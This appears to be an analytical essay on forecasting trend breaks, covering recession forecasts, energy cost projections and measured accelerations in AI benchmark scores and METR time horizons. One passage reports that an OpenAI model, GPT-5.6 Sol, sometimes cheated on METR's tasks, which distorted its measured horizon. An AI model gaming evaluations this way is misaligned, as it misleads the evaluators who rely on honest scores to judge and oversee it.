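*S* is the yield spread, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds minus the rate on three-month bills. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Because *b* is negative, a smaller spread means a higher chance of a fall. If *a* were −0.7 and *b* were −0.6, for example, a spread of 2 points would give a 3% chance and a spread of −1 point would give 46%.

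The spread can help predict a slowdown because a central bank that wants to slow the economy raises short-term interest rates, often above long-term ones, and the economy responds a few quarters later. To keep the comparison fair, Rudebusch and Williams estimated *a* and *b* for each forecast using only the data available at the time.

The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, with a fall in GDP counted as 1 and no fall as 0. Lower values are better.

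| Quarters ahead | Panel, 1968–2007 | Yield-curve model, 1968–2007 | Panel, 1988–2007 | Yield-curve model, 1988–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.261 | 0.313 | 0.193 | 0.251 |
| 1 | 0.291 | 0.296 | 0.196 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.214 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.307 | 0.244 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.342 | 0.311 | 0.259 | 0.220 |

The panel forecast the current quarter more accurately than the model, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The model was more accurate three and four quarters ahead. Its advantage at those horizons was statistically significant over the full period, but for 1988–2007 the significance depended on the measure of error.

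The model was still far from reliable at warning of a fall in GDP. GDP fell in 19 of the 154 quarters, so a forecaster who had known this rate in advance and always gave a 12% chance of a fall would have had an error of 0.329. For forecasts made four quarters ahead, the model's error was only about 5% below that, and the panel's was above it.

The panel's recession probabilities were also too high in ordinary times, an error that An and colleagues' count of warnings can't show. Throughout the long expansions of the 1990s and 2000s, the panel put the chance of a recession four quarters ahead at around 20%. Lahiri and Wang found that this probability was hardly any higher when a recession was coming.

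The forecasters could easily have used the yield spread, since economists had published its record by the late 1980s and anyone could look up the interest rates. According to Rudebusch and Williams, many forecasters acknowledged the record but argued that it didn't apply this time, because the economy had changed or special factors were affecting interest rates. In these broken-leg arguments, the forecasters thought they knew a fact that justified overriding the formula, and on average overriding it made them less accurate.

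Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, extended the comparison to include the 2007–09 recession and varied the period and the measure of output. The original findings held in every version. FORRT's replication database entry, *Forecasting Recessions*, also lists a 2024 study by Coe and Vahey, which found that the yield spread and a measure of financial conditions both did relatively well at the survey's longer horizons.

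The model can also produce false alarms. Short-term rates were above long-term rates throughout 2023 and for most of 2024, but American GDP grew in both years, so people who argued then that this time was different were right.

### Energy costs and solar growth

Economists failed to predict real breaks, but experts forecasting energy costs more often expected a slowdown that didn't happen. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts were ranges that experts had given in structured surveys, a method called expert elicitation, and the others came from two simple rules.

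Under Moore's law, as Meng and colleagues use the term, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling and production doubles every two years, cost falls by about 11% a year, and the two rules give the same forecast. If production then starts to double every year, cost falls by 20% a year under Wright's law, while a forecaster who follows Moore's law still expects 11%.

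The rules did better than the experts. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Their middle forecasts were closer to it for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from CMCC, a research institute involved in the work. But nearly all the forecasts, including those from the rules, were too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces.

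The experts' error can have two parts. Suppose a technology costs 100 today. The old trend leads to 40 in ten years, an expert forecasts 60, and the cost turns out to be 25. The gap between 40 and 25 is a real acceleration that both the expert and the trend missed. The gap between 60 and 40 is a slowdown that only the expert forecast. Meng and colleagues' results suggest that experts made both errors, since the rules were also too pessimistic, but less so than the experts.

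In 2009 and 2010, experts estimated what solar power would cost in 2030. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, show that by 2019 the actual cost was already below the experts' lowest values. The experts were too pessimistic, and they were also overconfident, because their ranges were too narrow to include what happened. Wind power experts also had to lower their forecasts, and in 2020 they expected future costs about 50% lower than experts had predicted in 2015.

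Official projections of global solar installations have a similar record. The trade publication pv magazine says the International Energy Agency's (IEA) repeated underestimates of solar growth are a running joke in the solar industry. A well-known chart compares a decade of IEA projections with the outcomes. The agency repeatedly projected that solar growth would soon slow, but it kept accelerating.

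A forecaster can predict such a slowdown without meaning to, as in the experiments on exponential growth. Suppose a country has 100 units of solar capacity and adds 30, or 30%, in the next year. If it keeps adding 30 units a year, after five years it will have 250 units instead of the 371 it would have at 30% annual growth, and its growth rate will have fallen below 14%. A forecast of constant yearly additions therefore implies a large break in the growth rate, even though it may feel like a forecast of no change.

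The IEA has a partial defence, because a projection isn't always a forecast. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) explains that many energy projections describe the best path under stated policies and costs. If governments then adopt stronger policies, the projection may still have been correct for the policies it assumed. This defence is weaker when new editions repeat the same error, since modellers could have learned that policies usually become stronger. It doesn't apply to the experts in Meng and colleagues' study, who were asked to estimate actual costs.

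Experts may know useful things about a technology but be bad at turning that knowledge into a cost estimate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and others in which experts rate the complexity of a technology's design and how much each project needs customising. The researchers then use data on similar technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. When they tested the method on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

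*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. According to pv magazine, about half of a set of solar projections to 2050 have prices above the 2023 level of roughly $500 per kilowatt.

These energy cases are not fully independent. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of Meng's co-authors, cautions in CMCC's article that the study covers one period and that the technologies are correlated. A single policy shift could have made most of the forecasts wrong at once.

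### Information, costs and frequency

The forecasters worked under very different conditions.

| | Company planners | Economists | Energy experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special information | The company's own plans | Little beyond public data | Technical knowledge, but little about future policy |
| How often breaks occur | Sales change often, mostly for a short time | Output falls in about 12% of years | Solar costs fell for decades with few interruptions |
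| Cost of a false alarm | Unsold stock, or empty shelves | Lost reputation, nervous markets | Too little investment in a cheap technology |
| Most common error | Inventing changes, especially upward ones | Missing recessions | Expecting too little progress |

Company planners have the best information about coming changes because their own company causes many of them, whereas economists get no comparable notice of a recession. Energy experts know a lot about solar cells, but how fast costs fell depended mainly on how many panels governments would pay people to install, which was outside the experts' field.

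The consequences of a public forecast also influence what forecasters are willing to predict. Rudebusch and Williams recount that in March 2007 the former central banker Alan Greenspan said an American recession was possible but unlikely that year. His remarks helped push the Dow Jones share index down by about 200 points in one morning. Wrongly warning of a recession in public also singles an economist out more than missing one, since many others miss it too.

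Most of the harm from missed recessions may fall on the public. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and fiscal problems were more likely in countries where past growth forecasts had been too optimistic. They used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of optimism from other causes. If they are right, missed breaks leave a country unprepared and also make the damage more likely.

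Energy experts found it embarrassing to forecast that costs would keep falling at the same rate. The researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though this had happened with solar power. Wrongly forecasting a slowdown is also expensive. Way et al. (2022) estimate that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, and planners who expect solar power to stay expensive will miss those savings.

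### When experts miss breaks and when they invent them

Economists and energy experts seem to have made opposite mistakes, but these could both come from a habit of pulling forecasts towards what the forecaster regards as normal. An economy normally grows a few per cent a year, so an economist with this habit forecasts growth and misses the recession. It isn't normal for a technology's cost to fall steeply year after year, so an energy expert with the same habit wrongly forecasts a break to slower change. The missed booms fit this explanation, as does Harvey and Reimers's finding that people damp steep trends and add growth to shallow ones.

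Company planners don't fit this pattern, because they changed the software's forecasts far too often. This may be because a planner who leaves every forecast alone seems to contribute nothing. Fildes and Goodwin suspected that some planners made tiny changes just to show that they were still doing their job. Planners also often heard stories about their products, usually hopeful ones. Economists have stories too, but they seem to use them mostly to explain why a warning doesn't apply.

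Experts are therefore most likely to miss a break when that kind of break is rare, when no scheduled event signals it, and when they would be embarrassed to be the only one warning of it. They are most likely to predict a break that doesn't happen when the current trend looks too steep to last, or when their job rewards them for changing a forecast. They do best when they know of a specific event that the past data don't reflect and have seen the effects of similar events.

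This argument rests on only three fields, and solar power is a famous example because experts forecast it so badly. Looking only at trends that continued makes every forecast of a slowdown look mistaken. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind power have grown more recently, but its growth then slowed sharply, so an expert who doubted that the growth would last was right. Even solar prices rose briefly in early 2021, when a shortage made polysilicon more expensive, and Gambhir warned that costs could reach a floor.

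A fairer test would collect steep trends before anyone knew how they would end, then count how often experts correctly predicted a slowdown. Meng and colleagues took a step in this direction with six technologies, but these are too few and too similar to settle the question.

AI forecasters share features with all three groups. They follow steep trends, as energy experts do, and most of them rely on public data, as economists do. But people inside an AI company may know its release plans, as a planner knows the date of a promotion. When an AI expert predicts a break, it therefore helps to ask which specific event or limit would cause it, how reliable the information about that cause is, and whether the existing trend already includes similar events. For example, larger models have arrived regularly for years, so the trend may already include the effect of the next one.

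## Measured changes of pace in AI capability

To judge whether AI experts missed a trend break, or predicted one that never came, we have to know which breaks occurred. Economists can look up whether output fell, but AI researchers have to estimate breaks from a few dozen test results, and their estimates depend on the measure they choose and the curve they fit to it.

### Fitting a line with a joint

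A common way to look for a break is a change-point fit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies one to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the index. A full change-point analysis then has four steps:

1. Fit one straight line to the scores.
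2. Fit two lines that meet at a joint, and move the joint until the errors are as small as possible.
3. Ask whether the fit has improved enough to justify the extra parameters.
4. Correct for having searched for the joint.

Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, although the two slopes imply about 85%.

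The third step matters because two lines always fit at least as well as one. Epoch AI compared the fits using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, on which lower is better. Both scores fall as the errors shrink and rise with each extra parameter, by 2 points for AIC and, with 17 data points, by 2.8 for BIC. The joint adds two parameters, its date and a second slope, which raises AIC by 4 points and BIC by 5.7. The published scores imply that the smaller errors lowered each score by 9.2 points, so two lines beat one on both measures.

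Epoch AI also refitted the lines to thousands of resampled versions of the data. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date when the lines meet. The data therefore support an acceleration much more strongly than they support April 2024 as its date.

The fourth step is the weak point. BIC penalises the joint as if it were an ordinary parameter, but searching 5,000 dates for the best one gives many chances to fit noise. If Epoch AI had named 8 April 2024 in advance, a straight trend with independent errors would produce an improvement this large less than 1% of the time. Because the date came from a search, the true figure is higher. To find it, a researcher would simulate many series without a break, search each one for its best joint, and count how often the improvement was at least as large as the real one. Resampling the real data wouldn't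 work, because the resampled series would inherit any bend in the original, even an accidental one.

Ho and colleagues ran simulations of this kind for a related method, which reports an acceleration when the slope after the joint exceeds the slope before it by a set factor. In simulated data without any acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. On the real data, it also put the joint in April 2024, and the slope after it was 1.95 times the slope before. This was just below their threshold of two, so by their own rule they hadn't detected an acceleration. The 38% rate doesn't apply directly to Epoch AI's fit, which used a different test, but it is a good reason not to rely on a change-point fit alone.

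### Predicting scores the curve hasn't seen

A tougher test is to fit a curve to early data and see how well it predicts later data. A breakpoint that only fits noise won't improve the predictions, because the later data won't repeat that noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on eight curves and four measures of capability, adding one result at a time and scoring each curve mainly on how well it predicted the following six months.

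Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines described each of the three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast.

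A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

Together, these results are good evidence that progress in mathematics and programming sped up in 2024. They are weaker evidence about AI in general, because developers have deliberately worked on these two subjects, where a computer can check the answers.

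A forecaster who extended the index's old pace from April 2024 would have been about 7 points too low a year later, nearly the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. An evaluator should count that error as failing to anticipate a break, rather than as misreading the trend visible at the time.

There is no sign of another break in the index since then. It rose at about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that record-setting reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

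### Rival curves

Epoch AI found that several other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines. These models are similar over past data, but their forecasts differ. The pair of lines implies steady progress from now on, while a hyperbolic curve, one of the eight candidates, reaches infinity on a particular date.

None of the eight was an S-curve, and Epoch AI didn't allow the smooth ones to bend downwards, so the comparison hardly tests whether progress has begun to level off gradually. It is still good evidence against a constant pace since 2023.

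METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-curve because growth in the horizon hasn't slowed and early values can't show where it would level off. That is a sound reason not to forecast with an S-curve, but it doesn't rule one out. A post on the forum LessWrong makes a broader claim in its title, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

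### METR's doubling times

In January 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 test tasks with a set of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon under both sets, with 95% intervals for some of the fits.

| Fitted from | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

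Progress seems to speed up twice in the right-hand column, but all three fits include every model released since 2024. If METR has overestimated a recent model, all three doubling times will be too short.

A single break can also produce the whole pattern. If a horizon doubled twice a year in 2022 and 2023 and four times a year in 2024 and 2025, it would double 12 times in four years, or every 122 days on average. The average would be 110 days if counted from the start of 2023, and 91 days from the start of 2024. The doubling time falls with each later start date, although the pace changed only once. To show two breaks, METR would need separate estimates for periods that don't overlap, and each would rest on only a handful of models.

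Changing the tasks also changed the measured pace. With the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while that of GPT-5, a later model, rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. The two columns cover slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes most of the change in individual horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

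On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's chance of success against task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old method penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated its 50% horizon. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

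METR didn't publish a new doubling time with the correction, but the effect on the trend is probably small. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled nearly eight times between January 2024 and November 2025, at 89 days per doubling. If the correction grew steadily from nothing to 20% over that period, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 92, which is far too small a change to erase the acceleration in 2024.

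### Scores that flatten near the top

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it can seem to slow down when the models haven't. Log-odds correct for this:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7. In Ho and colleagues' model of benchmark scores, equal steps in log-odds on the same benchmark correspond to equal steps in capability.

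| Change in score | Percentage points gained | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 12% | 10 | −3.9 | −2.0 | 1.9 |
| 50% to 87% | 37 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 88% to 98% | 10 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Scores near the bottom of the scale can mislead in the other direction. A rise from 2% to 12% to about 50% on a benchmark looks like a sudden acceleration, and a forecaster may mistake it for a breakthrough.

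Log-odds have their own problem near the top of the scale, where they magnify small differences. On a test with 100 questions, one more right answer takes a model from 98% to 99%, which raises its log-odds as much as going from 50% to 67%. If a few questions have wrong answer keys, scores will stall below 100% even for a perfect model, and log-odds will flatten too.

The choice of scale is also partly a convention. The forum post *General capability* describes someone whose chance of beating a rival on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, which are equal steps in log-odds. Those steps have a clear meaning only for that contest. The post compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A bend in the index might therefore disappear on another reasonable scale, so it makes sense to look for the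 same break in other measures.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR's horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can only measure it with tasks long enough for models to fail. Its set contains about 230 tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human time for 26 of those instead of measuring it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that horizon values above 16 hours are unreliable.

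The smaller, older task set had similar gaps at shorter task lengths. According to *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. A developer whose training happened to suit a few of those tasks could have changed the measured trend without meaning to.

Small choices have large effects on horizon estimates close to the length of the longest tasks in the set. METR estimates a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers this to about 7 hours. Counting the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes lowers it from 12 hours to 9, even though this improves the model's results. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain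 it.

The clearest example is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on the tasks. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

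If Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had doubled every 89 days, it would have reached about 40 hours by July 2026, when OpenAI released Sol. A forecaster could use the first figure to claim that progress has stalled and the last to claim that it has accelerated sharply. The two figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or over a year of progress at the recent pace.

METR considers none of the three figures robust, so it judged what Sol can do from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. That is reasonable for assessing one model, but an estimate based on the trend can't also be evidence of whether the trend has broken. The horizon therefore can't show whether the pace changed again in 2026, and it isn't grounds for counting experts' forecasts for this period as right or wrong.

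### What caused the speed-up

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models but acknowledges that several changes came within the same few months. Developers let models use more computation for each answer, and they relied more on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The effects of these changes can't be separated using the trend data.

The dates don't seem to fit this explanation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, also on LessWrong, points out that the faster trend in METR's data starts around February or March 2024, while OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until September. Several models that don't reason in steps also lie on the faster trend.

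A sudden jump could explain the early start. A fit whose two lines must meet at a joint cannot represent a jump, so it places the joint earlier to give the second line time to rise. In Epoch AI's latest figures for the index, for example, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 on 12 September 2024 and the line for other models is at 132.6. If extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. A joint in early 2024 is therefore compatible with a cause in September.

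Progress among non-reasoning models also seems to have accelerated. In Epoch AI's data, their record score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Part of this difference may come from an imprecise estimate of GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. But even if GPT-4's true score was 121, progress was about twice as fast in the later year. Reasoning models probably account for much of the overall acceleration, but something else may have started it.

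### Whether the faster pace will last

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post on METR's January figures, forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (RL) takes up a large share of compute spending. A developer can multiply its RL spending by ten while RL is 1% of the budget, but not when it is already half. If the faster pace came from RL's growing share of spending, it should end when RL spending can grow only as fast as the total budget.

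People who expect further acceleration usually argue that AI systems will speed up AI research, which will produce better systems sooner. Ho and colleagues note that this could make their straight-line forecast too low, while a slowdown in the growth of training compute could make it too high.

A few months of data may not be enough to show which of these views is right. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4. If the pace changed just after 9 June 2026, the date of the last record in its data, the index would be at about 166 on 1 January if the pace had fallen back to the old 6 points a year, or about 178 if it had doubled. Even after nearly seven months, either of these large changes would only just have moved the index outside the interval.

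A single model outside the interval wouldn't be enough to show a change of pace, since one in ten should land there by chance. Evidence of a slowdown would need to be several new records in a row below the line, on benchmarks where models still have room to improve. Evidence of acceleration would need to be a gap above the line that widens with each record, because a gap that stays the same size is a one-off jump. The case for acceleration would be stronger if the gap also widened on tests outside mathematics and programming. METR's horizon could help settle the question only if it were measured on more tasks that take people days or weeks.

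An evaluator who doesn't want to wait that long can use a more sensitive alarm. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up, but it also averaged 38% false alarms when nothing had changed.

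## Expert forecasts of AI benchmarks

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them. A forecast may be too low because forecasters expected a trend they could already see to slow, or because progress sped up after they answered. To tell these two causes apart, we have to compare each forecast with the data available when it was made.

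### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group set up a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their forecasts with the best scores as of 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
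|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On adversarial CIFAR-10, the forecasters expected too much progress.

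Forecasters had hardly any trend in MATH scores to damp. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and a reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that researchers had tested only two language models by then. Minerva, a language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, later reached 50.3%. Its developers published this result on the day the contest closed. The record was still about 7% a day earlier, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed then.

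Forecasters predicted a score of 21% on the MATH benchmark for June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%.

| Period | Forecast gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to June 2022 | 0.67 | 2.61 |
| June 2022 to June 2023 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Most of the error came from the first period, and the forecast pace for the second was only slightly too slow. This looks like a jump in level rather than a lasting change in the growth rate. Extrapolating from the jump would have given a forecast of about 95% for June 2023, which would also have been badly wrong.

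The contestants could have anticipated a large jump without knowing about Minerva. The same reader suggested checking how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On one of these, LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Hypermind's software limited how wide some forecasts could be, which may have made the forecasters look overconfident. Eli Lifland, a contestant, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his MMLU interval would have contained the result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast of 2026 MATH scores that had no such limit. The score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so neither the software nor low pay explains the surprise.

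### Using what was already known

A year later the contestants underestimated progress on MMLU again. Their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, which was probably less than existing methods could already achieve. In July 2022 Steinhardt pointed out that combining the methods of two existing systems would give a score of about 74.2%. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the actual result, from GPT-4, was far outside the contestants' predicted range.

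Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 by listing possible improvements, such as larger models and better ways of prompting them, and estimating how much each would add. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had expected only some of the improvements to arrive, but most did, and he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data as well. Because he had written down specific causes, he could check his reasoning afterwards as well as his numbers.

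Two good forecasts are too few to show that this method works in general. The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better on the same questions, and Steinhardt had just learned from a year in which almost everybody's forecasts were too low.

Someone with inside information could have done even better. One contestant commented that they had skipped the question because they had known GPT-4's MMLU score for months before the public did. Another reader thought they should have used the information, and a third replied that this would have broken their duty of secrecy to OpenAI. A public contest may therefore exclude people who know that a jump is coming.

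### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other publications from the institute list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

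By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts. The Olympiad question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

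| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought that rapid progress was unlikely, but the experts gave it two and a half times the superforecasters' average probability.

Some superforecasters seem to have missed a break that had already happened. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, just above Minerva's score. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stage, and at least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future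 progress".

The 2024 speed-up can't explain all of the forecasting error. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. A well-chosen 95th percentile should leave only a 5% chance of a higher score, so the tournament forecasts already looked too low eight months before Epoch AI's fitted trend bends upwards. The later speed-up may have made the errors worse, particularly on the Olympiad question.

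### Too much progress in climate technology

The tournament's participants made the opposite mistake about two climate technologies.

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters answered questions about both AI and climate technology, so a general reluctance to predict change doesn't explain their AI forecasts. If they had doubled every change they expected, their AI forecasts would have improved, but their climate forecasts would have got worse. The experts on each subject expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

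This may be why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public performed 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The median did not beat trend extrapolation, but there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

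Those conditions don't hold for AI benchmarks, where a no-change forecast is wrong as soon as a better model appears. Extrapolation also depends on the scale used. Extending the rise in MATH scores from 6.9% to 50.3% in a straight line gives an impossible score of roughly 175% for the end of 2024, while extending it in log-odds gives 99.9%. So although the tournament's overall result shows that its participants added little to simple rules across many subjects, it doesn't show which rule someone forecasting AI progress should follow.

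The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100.

### Better forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better in the next large test. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

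| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

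The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model where available. In log-odds, the forecasters expected about half the actual gain on Cybench and about twice the actual gain on SWE-bench Verified. These errors are proportionally about equal, although one is 20 percentage points and the other is 7.

The forecasters' written reasons help explain both errors. At least some of the Cybench error came from forecasters who ignored a known trend and argued instead that the tasks were hard. Others thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters argued that companies were working hard on the test and that scores usually rise quickly in the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and found it puzzling that scores didn't rise further.

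The high accuracy of the median FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had reached about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had already passed the median end-of-2025 forecast made before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, the earlier forecasts were around 30 points too low and the later ones around 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% seems to have been accurate because it combined the two groups.

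Forecasters who answered before o3 was announced did not predict the jump in scores, and those who answered afterwards expected too much further progress. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% and admits to having given o3 too much weight. The jump was also smaller than it first looked, because o3's best score in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%.

The uncertainty ranges were much better calibrated than in Steinhardt's contest. Across the five benchmarks, the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average. However, fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

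These forecasters were atypical experts. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They made errors in both directions, although such a group might be expected to overestimate progress. Chance could explain any difference in benchmark accuracy between those who expected such machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

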